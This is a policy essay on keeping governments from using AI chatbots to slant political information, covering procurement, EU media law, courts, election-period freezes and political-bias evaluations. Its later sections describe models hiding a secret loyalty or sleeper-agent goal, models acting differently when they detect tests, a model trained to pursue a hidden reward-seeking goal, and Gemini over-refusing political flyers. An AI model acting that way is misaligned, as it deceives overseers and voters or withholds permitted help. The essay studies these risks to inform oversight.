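Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This makes it harder for officials to use contracts to pressure suppliers into changing their models. Each supplier has a smaller contract to lose by refusing, and officials would have to make the same improper request to several companies, any of which might disclose it.

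Counting suppliers can overstate the protection that a multi-supplier rule provides. Economists calculate the effective number of suppliers by squaring each supplier's share of the work, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. A ministry that gives three suppliers 40%, 30% and 30% of its work has about 2.9 effective suppliers, or 1.9 if the two smaller ones build on the same underlying model. With a split of 80%, 10% and 10%, it has only about 1.5, even if all three models are different. An incumbent could therefore obey a three-supplier rule and still give nearly all the work to one friendly company.

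Having several suppliers also doesn't prevent the ministry from making the change itself. As the operator, it can forbid all three chatbots from discussing "pending legal matters". A minister with two replacements available can also more easily drop a company that refuses a request, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. The government therefore also needs to publish its criteria and contracts, so that a rejected company or a journalist can check whether officials followed their own rules.

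Article 25 of the EU's Media Freedom Act requires something similar for state advertising. Public authorities must publish their criteria before they spend the money. Every year they must also publish the name of each media company or online platform they paid, the business group it belongs to and the amount. These disclosures would make a favour exchange like Hungary's much easier to spot.

The Act only partly covers AI companies. Google and Meta run online platforms, so the rule on criteria may apply to some of their contracts. A company that only sells AI models probably falls outside it. Article 25 also leaves ordinary procurement law unchanged.

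### How governments have applied the advertising rules

Most governments have been slow to comply. MJRC's *Media Capture Monitoring Report* compared eight countries in 2025 and found that only Finland was close to full compliance. None of the other seven had a fully transparent and fair system for awarding state advertising. *Media Freedom Report 2026*, from the civil-liberties network Liberties, covers 22 countries and found that the Act had had little impact by spring 2026. NUNS's *EMFA’s first birthday with a broken promise to journalists* (2026) reports that, by the European Federation of Journalists' count, four countries had implemented the Act correctly after a year and 23 lagged behind.

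*2026 Rule of Law report* (Lacourt, 2026) summarises a European Commission review that found new advertising laws in Croatia, Greece, Latvia, Malta, Slovakia and Slovenia. Slovenia's law makes publishers' state funding public, and Liberties considers it a model for other countries. Slovakia also has a new advertising law, but Liberties describes its public broadcaster as captured by the state, so a government can evidently pass a law on one method of control while continuing to use another.

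Hungary under Fidesz complied with none of its duties under the Act, according to Mertek's *Monitoring the implementation of the European Media Freedom Act Report II* (2026). The office that bought state advertising had not published its criteria as required. In December 2025 the Commission opened an infringement case, its first action under the Act according to Eunews (2025). The case also covered public broadcasting and the independence of regulators, according to IPI (2025), a press-freedom organisation. Hungarians voted four months later, so even an unusually fast case would hardly have affected the campaign.

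### A judge of neutrality outside the government

A contract can require an official chatbot to treat all parties alike. If a body outside the government tests the chatbot and can order corrections, fewer citizens will use a slanted version. Under the American purchasing rules, the government does the testing itself. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations objected to this in August, while the GSA clause was still a draft. They argued that the draft used words such as "objectivity" without explaining how to measure them, and that officials could use their own benchmarks to press developers into serving one administration's politics. They wanted the requirement deleted rather than the testing moved to another body.

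Much of their objection would also apply to an outside judge, because somebody would still have to define neutrality. This would be easier if the contract required only that the chatbot handle the same facts in the same way, whichever party they concern. If prosecutors are investigating a minister but not the minister's opponent, accurate answers about the two should differ. If prosecutors are investigating both, the chatbot should not mention one inquiry and hide the other. Nobody would have to decide whether a tax cut was a good idea, although people would still argue about which cases are alike.

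In 2026, France's media regulator, Arcom, issued a formal notice to the news channel CNews for an obvious and persistent lack of differing viewpoints, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS 2026-7* (2026). Requiring a persistent pattern gives a regulator less scope to punish a single unwelcome remark. But CNews is a right-wing channel, and some of its viewers will presumably see the notice as an attempt by a state body to silence critics. A regulator under an incumbent's control could use the same power to silence critics.

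An incumbent could also satisfy the neutrality rule by having the chatbot refuse every political question. This would treat the parties identically but hide more about the governing party, because it is the one spending public money. The contract would therefore need to require the chatbot to answer basic factual questions about public officials.

Deleting all neutrality rules would let developers, whom voters can't vote out, decide how their models describe politicians. A company hoping for public contracts might favour the government without being asked. The Media Freedom Act has a related weakness in its protection for journalism on online platforms. Van Drunen (2026) argues in *Institutionalising platform dependence* that the Act may strengthen platforms' discretion over journalism instead of limiting it, because it relies on them to carry out its procedures.

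The best compromise is probably to apply a narrow neutrality rule to systems that the government buys, owns or funds, and to leave the rest to competition and public testing. Companies would keep a great deal of power over privately sold chatbots, but that seems less dangerous than letting an incumbent's appointees judge the political answers of every chatbot in the country.

### Regulators with fixed terms and several parties

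An outside oversight body offers little protection if the incumbent can choose or dismiss its members. Fixed terms and cross-party appointment are meant to prevent this, and so keep a government from using licences or neutrality rules against its critics. Public broadcasters have used both methods for decades, with mixed results. In July 2025, shortly before the Media Freedom Act's rules on public broadcasters took effect, Reporters Without Borders found political pressure on public media in more than half of EU countries, according to Agence Europe's *Public media are under political pressure in more than half of EU*.

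Courthouse News reports that Hungary's parliament chose the members of the Media Council, which awarded radio licences, and that critics said Orbán loyalists filled it. Parliamentary appointment protects the opposition only if the governing party needs its votes. A two-thirds voting requirement usually forces a compromise, but it fails when one party holds two-thirds of the seats, as Fidesz did for most of its time in office and Tisza does now.

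Fixed terms also created a problem when the government changed, because Tisza could either leave Fidesz's appointees in place for years or break the rule that protected them. It chose to remove them with a law that passed by 145 votes to 39, according to Teraz.sk's *V Maďarsku sa skončilo doterajšie vedenie verejnoprávnych médií* (2026). The law ended the terms of the Media Council's members and the public broadcaster's executives on 27 June.

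Article 5 of the Media Freedom Act allows a government to dismiss a public broadcaster's managers early only in exceptional cases, for reasons set out in advance, and lets those managers challenge the dismissal in court. Removing all of them by statute is hard to reconcile with that rule. Leaving them in place would have preserved a captured system, but removing them gives the next Hungarian government a precedent for dismissing the boards.

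The law also created a nine-member board to monitor the independence and finances of public media. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the governing party nominates three members, opposition parties nominate three, and professional media organisations nominate three. The parties' nominees serve four years and the professionals five, so the board need not change all at once. If the board decides by simple majority, the governing party needs two votes beyond those of its three nominees. An incumbent could seek them among the professional organisations' nominees, perhaps by funding friendly organisations, or could help a loyal small party claim an opposition seat.

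*Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia, de pár politikai kinevezett mindent* (Serdült, 2026) welcomes the draft public media law's balanced boards and openly advertised posts, but warns that several of its other rules could be abused to undermine newsrooms. It is too early to know whether this will happen.

Liberties reports that a dispute over appointments paralysed the leadership of Italy's public broadcaster, and that politically appointed boards in Malta and Romania interfere with editorial decisions. Estonia recently required that experts make up a majority of its public broadcaster's council. Finland is the only country in MJRC's comparison where regulators are largely independent in practice. This may be due more to Finland's politics than to its appointment rules, since Liberties finds that media are freer wherever the rule of law is stronger.

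A government that can't choose an institution's board can still cut the institution's funding. The Czech government plans to abolish the licence fees that fund public television and radio. Novinky's *Zrušení poplatků pro ČT a ČRo budí u Evropské komise obavy* (2026) reports that the European Commission noted concerns about this in July 2026. Zachová's *Komise zkoumá plány vlády na financování veřejnoprávních médií* (2026) reports that by November the Commission had written to Prague and received a reply. Abolishing an unpopular fee is a legitimate policy, but a broadcaster that depends on the annual budget has to ask the government for money every year. For the same reason, a body that judges official chatbots would need several years of guaranteed funding.

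### Courts, and the five years Klubrádió waited

Courts can restore a supplier that the government has excluded or a model it has refused to approve. Courts eventually ruled in favour of Klubrádió, a Hungarian radio station whose guests often criticised Orbán's government. The Media Council had refused to renew its licence because the station had twice broken a rule requiring monthly reports on its broadcasting quotas. The council then rejected the station's bid for the same frequency because of errors in the programme schedule and the station's negative net worth, although the call for bids had set no condition on net worth.

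Klubrádió, an independent Hungarian radio station, went off the air in February 2021, and the European Commission sued Hungary in July 2022 (Zaikova, *EU Court finds Hungary unlawfully closed independent radio station “Klubradio”*). In February 2026, the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law and violated freedom of expression (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations*, 2026). The station's reporting failures were minor, and it had already corrected them and paid the penalties. By the time of the ruling, Hungary had held its 2022 general election with Klubrádió broadcasting only online.

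Five years is far longer than most AI models stay on sale. Courts can act much faster, as when Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in under three weeks, although another court later upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon systems. An incumbent can lengthen a case by appealing, keeping evidence secret or citing a technical fault instead of its political motive. Even a government that expects to lose in court may therefore gain by excluding a model critical of it shortly before an election.

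To reduce delays for media companies, Article 21 of the Media Freedom Act requires governments to give reasons for measures that affect editorial independence and to follow a timetable set in advance, and it lets the companies appeal to an independent body. But the Act sets no deadline in days. A stronger rule for AI would automatically suspend any exclusion imposed in the six months before an election, unless officials convinced a judge within a few days that the model posed an urgent danger. This would keep some unsafe models in use a little longer, so the judge would need the power to hear secret evidence at once.

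Courts also depend on somebody bringing a case. A company excluded from government contracts has a reason to sue, but one that quietly softened its AI system's answers and kept its contract does not. Citizens who received the softened answers don't know what was left out. Judicial review therefore protects suppliers from punishment much better than it protects voters from suppliers who trade softer answers for contracts.

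### Official chatbots before an election

Some democracies restrict government publicity before a vote. Brazil, for example, bans most advertising by public bodies in the three months before an election for the offices that control them. Its electoral court can also punish an incumbent who campaigns with public resources, though the penalty may come after the vote. In June 2023, eight months after the election, the court barred Jair Bolsonaro from office for eight years because, while president, he had attacked the voting system at a meeting with foreign ambassadors that state television broadcast.

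Extending such limits to official chatbots would reduce the number of voters who get a slanted answer in the last weeks before the vote, when its effect has the least time to fade. When the campaign began, the ministry running the chatbot would have to freeze its standing instructions, its filters and the documents it draws on. The ministry could still correct an office's opening hours or add a flood warning, but it would have to log every change, and an outside body could reverse any of them. If a user asked about a candidate or a corruption inquiry, the chatbot would link to the election authority or the prosecutors instead of refusing to answer.

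The minister's advisers could get round the freeze by adding their forbidden topic a week before it starts. To prevent this, the outside body would have to test the chatbot and approve its instructions before the freeze begins. A procedure in Hungary's new advertising law could serve as a starting point. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it lets a broadcaster ask the Media Council to decide within 15 days whether an announcement is forbidden political advertising. Fifteen days would be too slow during a campaign but quick enough for a check beforehand.

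The same Hungarian law restricts every party but can still help the incumbent. It bans political advertising outside the official campaign, so a new party can't advertise early to introduce itself, while ministers continue to appear in the news. Limits on official chatbots don't have this drawback, because the opposition has no official chatbots. But they wouldn't cover an incumbent who gets the same help from a popular national model, unless the law also covered state-owned models.

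### Publishing requests to change a model's answers

No law seems to require a government to publish every request it makes to change a model's answers. Such a rule would discourage improper requests by making them embarrassing, and would warn users who otherwise get no signal that something is missing. For each request, the government could publish the authority that made it, the supplier that received it, the change requested, the law or contract behind it and whether the supplier complied.

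A government required to record its requests to AI suppliers could leave some out. The European Media Freedom Act addresses a similar problem in state advertising by requiring information from both sides. Public authorities must publish what they spend on advertising with each outlet, and under Article 6 each outlet must publish how much state advertising money it receives. If the totals differ, someone has made a mistake or is hiding something. Ministries and AI suppliers could likewise keep separate records of requests for an independent body to compare.

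The Act's advertising figures appear only once a year, which is too slow for an election. A request made in January might not become public until after an October vote. Disclosure within thirty days would be more useful, and perhaps within a week during a campaign.

Some government requests to restrict a model's answers should stay secret for a time. If a model explains how to exploit a flaw in hospital software, publishing the request to block that answer could alert attackers. But a ministry could also cite security to hide a request about an embarrassing contract. A judge or a cross-party committee could review the secret requests and publish how many there were and when each will become public.

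Disclosure is weakest against pressure that never takes the form of a request. Google has published figures since 2010 on government demands to remove content, but such figures can't include informal remarks or a company's guess about what a minister wants. A disclosure law could lead officials to hint instead of making requests. It would still have some value, because hints are less precise than instructions and a supplier can more easily pretend not to understand them. Detecting influence that disclosure misses requires testing the models.

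### Why a governing party might accept limits

Most of these safeguards need the support of the people they restrict. A governing party might support them because it could soon be in opposition, where the same limits would protect it. Scholars of constitutional courts call this the insurance argument. Forethought applies a version of it to AI, arguing that even the most powerful leaders would want strong protections if they didn't know who would hold power.

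Suppose a party has a chance w of winning the next election. If it wins, it could gain g by using AI powers against its rivals. If it loses, the new government could use them to do it harm h. Limits that start after the election are worth accepting if

(1 − w)h > wg.

With a gain of 4 and a harm of 6, the party should accept limits if its chance of winning is below 60%. This assumes that the other side would obey them. If the chance of that is only 50%, the limits offer half the expected protection, and the party should accept them only if its chance of winning is below about 43%. A party that distrusts its rivals therefore has less reason to accept limits, even though it has more to fear from those rivals.

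An incumbent is more likely to agree to limits that start after the next election, because immediate limits would remove whatever advantage the restricted powers offer in that election. The delay, however, leaves voters unprotected for one more campaign.

The argument fails when an incumbent is confident of winning. It can also fail because a party that can use AI to raise its chance of re-election has less need for insurance against losing. A party that expects to lose can instead fill courts and commissions with loyalists on long terms, which protects only that party. Fidesz's choices for the National Election Commission, for example, can serve until 2031.

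Tisza created opposition seats on the new media board although it could have passed a law without them. It may have wanted insurance against losing power, but its promise of free media and its obligation to bring Hungary into line with EU law could also explain the decision.

A governing party can also misjudge its chances of staying in power. Fidesz's leaders seem to have believed their own propaganda about a weak opposition, and their government asked the EU's highest court to annul the Media Freedom Act. Fidesz is now in opposition, and the Act is one of the few limits on the new government's media policy that parliament can't repeal.

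## Safeguards in the models and the companies that build them

AI developers can adopt safeguards without waiting for legislation. They can refuse some government requests, let outsiders inspect their work, and train models to treat political parties alike. But they can drop these safeguards just as freely, so voters need some way to check that the safeguards exist and work.

### Scoring a pair of opposing requests

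Developers often test neutrality by giving a model the same task from two opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs of prompts on 150 American political topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. A second model grades each pair of answers. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, this grader has three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives the third option a probability above 50%, and the tested model's score is the share of pairs that pass.

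Suppose one request is for an essay arguing that Democrats have the better healthcare policy, and the other is for the same essay about Republicans. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats and a few bullet points for the Republicans, the grader might put 70% on the Democratic essay being better, 5% on the Republican one and 25% on "similar", so the pair fails. If the model writes a full essay for each side, the grader might put 65% on "similar", and the pair passes.

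This score does not measure the direction of any bias. A model that scores 94.9% fails about 69 of the 1,350 pairs, and it would get the same score whether all 69 failures favoured the Democrats or were evenly split.

In Anthropic's first published comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The share of political requests the model refused fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

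Claude models graded all these answers, including those from competitors' models. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time on even-handedness, but two graders that pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

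OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an angry liberal version through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

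OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about subjects such as recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of bias in political answers. The test also excluded answers that draw on a web search, which is how a chatbot would learn of a recent scandal.

Anthropic published its first comparison while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. The bias may have been real. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many of them more neutral. But a developer that moves its model to the right under a Republican government may be correcting a bias or pleasing the incumbent, and a score that doesn't show which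 way a model leans can't distinguish between the two.

### Outside tests that disagree

Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six AI models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared the 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no single party and usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, deviating significantly on migration, crime and gender.

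Grok 4 had scored 96% on Anthropic's test. The researchers may have used a different version, but the two tests also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides when asked and still favor one side when the user doesn't specify one.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the research studio Convovo required two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, so part of the slant may come from the sources a model finds.

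OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the interface for software developers, and that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps did refuse to choose, but Convovo's Tapan Parikh later used simple prompts to get largely the same recommendations from them (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). The developer interface also matters for official chatbots, because a ministry's contractor would probably build on it.

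Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test on real accounts that supports OpenAI's description of ChatGPT. In the test, 160 American users asked the same questions with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. An auditor who opens a new account for every test would miss this shift. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) likewise reports that chatbots avoided recommending a party, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

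### Government and opposition

None of these tests was designed to detect a model that favours whoever is in office. Such a model could look perfectly balanced between left and right. Suppose it rates the governing party 10 points more favourably than the opposition, whichever party that is, and auditors test it in as many countries with left-wing governments as with right-wing ones:

| | Left in government | Right in government | Average |
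|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt towards the left-wing party | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Tilt towards the governing party | +10 | +10 | +10 |

A test in one country at one time can't separate bias toward a party from bias toward whoever holds office. Republicans held the White House when Convovo ran its study, so Grok's choices helped the governing party and GPT's helped the opposition. The results by district suggest that party mattered more than office. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, where the sitting member would usually be a Republican. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. A model that simply favoured sitting members would have chosen mostly Republicans in the first group and mostly Democrats in the second.

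The companies' tests also provide little evidence about other countries. Anthropic's topics are American, and OpenAI started with American English, although it reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. Commercial models often describe governments with little press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English, so a good English score doesn't show that a model treats Turkish parties fairly in Turkish. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests that cover political systems worldwide and measure authoritarian tendencies as well as left-right leanings.

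A neutral model may not stay neutral after a customer configures it. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, as long as they follow its usage policy. Claude's neutrality score therefore measures the model before a ministry adds its own instructions, and the model may behave differently afterward.

### Company rules against helping someone seize power

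Some developers have written rules for their models that go beyond neutrality. Forethought recommends that these rules require AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Anthropic trains Claude on a published document it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The document's criteria for legitimacy are whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the action is open or concealed. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, prohibits using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode people's participation in civic life.

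These rules guard against a coup better than against a small abuse. When the transport ministry forbids its chatbot to discuss "pending legal matters", the restriction looks ordinary, and nothing available to the model shows that it protects a minister. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should follow such restrictions if they plausibly have a legitimate purpose, but it should also tell users when there is something it can't help with, whatever the customer's instructions. If the chatbot does so, the woman renewing her licence at least learns that she should look elsewhere.

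Some evidence, most of it from Anthropic, suggests that Claude models follow their rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution and cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes simulated attempts to manipulate public opinion with fake personas and invented content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of the simulated conversations and Opus 4.7 in 94%.

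Anthropic introduced a harder version of the test for Mythos 5.1, with 16 scenarios that include adapting state-aligned messages for new audiences and profiling dissidents. Several requests look like routine work, such as editing text or sorting posts. In one case, the model helped write messages for a social-media campaign but declined to produce a posting schedule or fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. In separate tests without the instructions and monitoring that Anthropic adds in its products, the model did worse than its predecessor on requests involving tracking and surveillance.

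Models increasingly detect that someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness seems to have influenced a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A high score could therefore partly reflect a model behaving well because it has detected the test.

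### Searching for a hidden loyalty

Someone could also train a model to hide a bias so that it passes every test. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty, where the system appears to serve the law or the public while advancing the interests of a small group. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted the automated scorers used in training would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only question the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

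Forethought recommends that auditors inspect the model, its training data and the code used to train it. Auditors who only ask the model questions can easily miss a rare behaviour. If a model protects the governing party when answering one in every 10,000 political questions, perhaps those about a minister's bribes, an auditor who asks 1,000 questions at random has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it do so.

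One exercise with four teams doesn't show how often such audits would succeed. The people who hid the goal gave three of the teams full access, but a company or ministry with something to hide could remove the incriminating training data before an audit. Forethought warns that detection could be especially hard if a developer's technology is far ahead of its overseers'.

A government customer may have good reasons to refuse an audit. Its version of a model may have been trained on classified documents, which an auditor with access to the weights could extract. Officials may also worry that enemies could learn from an outside report how to deceive the system. But the same refusal would protect an incumbent who had ordered a loyal model. The California court found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so the supplier can't be relied on to notice later changes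 either.

Auditors with security clearance could work for a court or a cross-party committee instead of the ministry. They would examine the version of the model in use, since an audit of the public version would not cover what officials added afterwards. They could keep the details secret and publish only whether the model passed. The public would still have to trust the court or committee, but would not have to trust the ministry or the supplier alone.

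### Whether safety research helps censors

Better methods of controlling models might also make the models easier to abuse. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment research is improving tools that governments can use for censorship, because its methods work for whatever values the user chooses.

Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These numbers far exceed the minimums in the published national standard. Ball and Hackemann also describe how Elon Musk had Grok changed to fit his views, apparently through its standing instructions. Some of the changes led it to praise Hitler. More precise methods would let the next person slant a model without such an obvious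 accident.

Ball and Hackemann write that some people might want to stop alignment research altogether. On this view, adults should be free to ask a model for whatever they like, just as they can write whatever they like in a word processor, and the tricks that get round a model's safeguards are useful protection against censorship. Ball and Hackemann reject this view because models without safeguards can help criminals and have already harmed vulnerable people, and because control will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision.

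Ball and Hackemann argue that legal protection for free speech requires governments willing and able to enforce it, and that many countries lack such laws. They are answering a possible objection that the danger is exaggerated, since a government that wants censorship can simply ban foreign models, and courts in democracies protect free speech. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a model to censor, but it might protect a private company that chose to slant its model.

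Their argument is convincing about the methods but less so about how much new research adds. An incumbent can already use a one-sentence instruction and a filter to stop a chatbot from discussing an inquiry. Better alignment could make this harder if a developer used it to train a model that reliably told users about forbidden topics. Much depends on whether customers can override the developer's rules.

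Ball and Hackemann want developers to reveal more about how they train their models, at least to independent auditors, and don't propose keeping the methods secret. They also want users to have several models to choose from, and they ask researchers to discuss misuse honestly in their papers. Many researchers now treat the subject as a formality.

### Models that citizens can run themselves

An open-weight model gives citizens an alternative to a supplier the government controls. A university or newspaper can download the model, remove a slant and offer the result to the public. The original developer can't withdraw the downloaded copies. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

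Open weights also help people check official chatbots. If a ministry says which open-weight model its chatbot uses, anyone can download the original and ask both the same questions several times to rule out ordinary variation between attempts. If the original consistently explains a corruption inquiry from a document the user supplies, and the ministry's chatbot consistently refuses to discuss the same document, the difference must come from the ministry's retraining, instructions or filters.

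A government can download an open-weight model and retrain it, removing the developer's political safeguards. Osmonbekov reports an experiment in which the original Llama 2 called China an autocracy, but described it as democratic after training on 64,000 state-scripted articles. The retraining did not require approval from Meta, which made Llama. To change a closed model, a government might have to persuade the developer.

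The incumbent also reaches users more easily. People visit a ministry's website because they need a licence, whereas they have to learn that a university's chatbot exists and choose to open it. A government can also make open-weight models harder to get. According to Ball and Hackemann, China blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing these models, in 2023. Open weights therefore protect people best in countries with a free internet and organisations that can afford to run large models.

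### When the law orders the slant

A company's voluntary rules are weakest when the government of its main market requires it to break them. A foreign company can refuse and leave. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 by redirecting users to Hong Kong, and its share of the market shrank. A company that earns most of its money in the country can't leave so easily, and its staff may face prosecution if it refuses.

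A company ordered to restrict its model can still try to limit the damage, for example by confining the restriction to the country that ordered it. Ball and Hackemann point out that separate versions are costly and complicated, which may tempt a company to apply the strictest country's rules to everyone. Models already sometimes apply foreign restrictions too widely. When researchers in Australia asked Gemini 3 Pro for flyers criticising foreign leaders, it refused all five requests about Cambodia's king and four of the five about Thailand's. According to Osmonbekov, its reasoning in nearly all these refusals mentioned those countries' criminal laws, although the user was in neither country.

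A company can also obey the law by having its chatbot refuse openly instead of giving a false answer. If the chatbot says the law prevents it from discussing a subject, users know to look elsewhere. Governments may discourage open refusals too, as China's national standard does, but the contrast between Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM-4 suggests that companies have some choice even there.

In a democracy, the company can challenge the order in court and tell the public about it. If it loses, leaving the market may let it avoid complying but could also help the incumbent, because its former users would have one fewer supplier and some might move to the government's national model.
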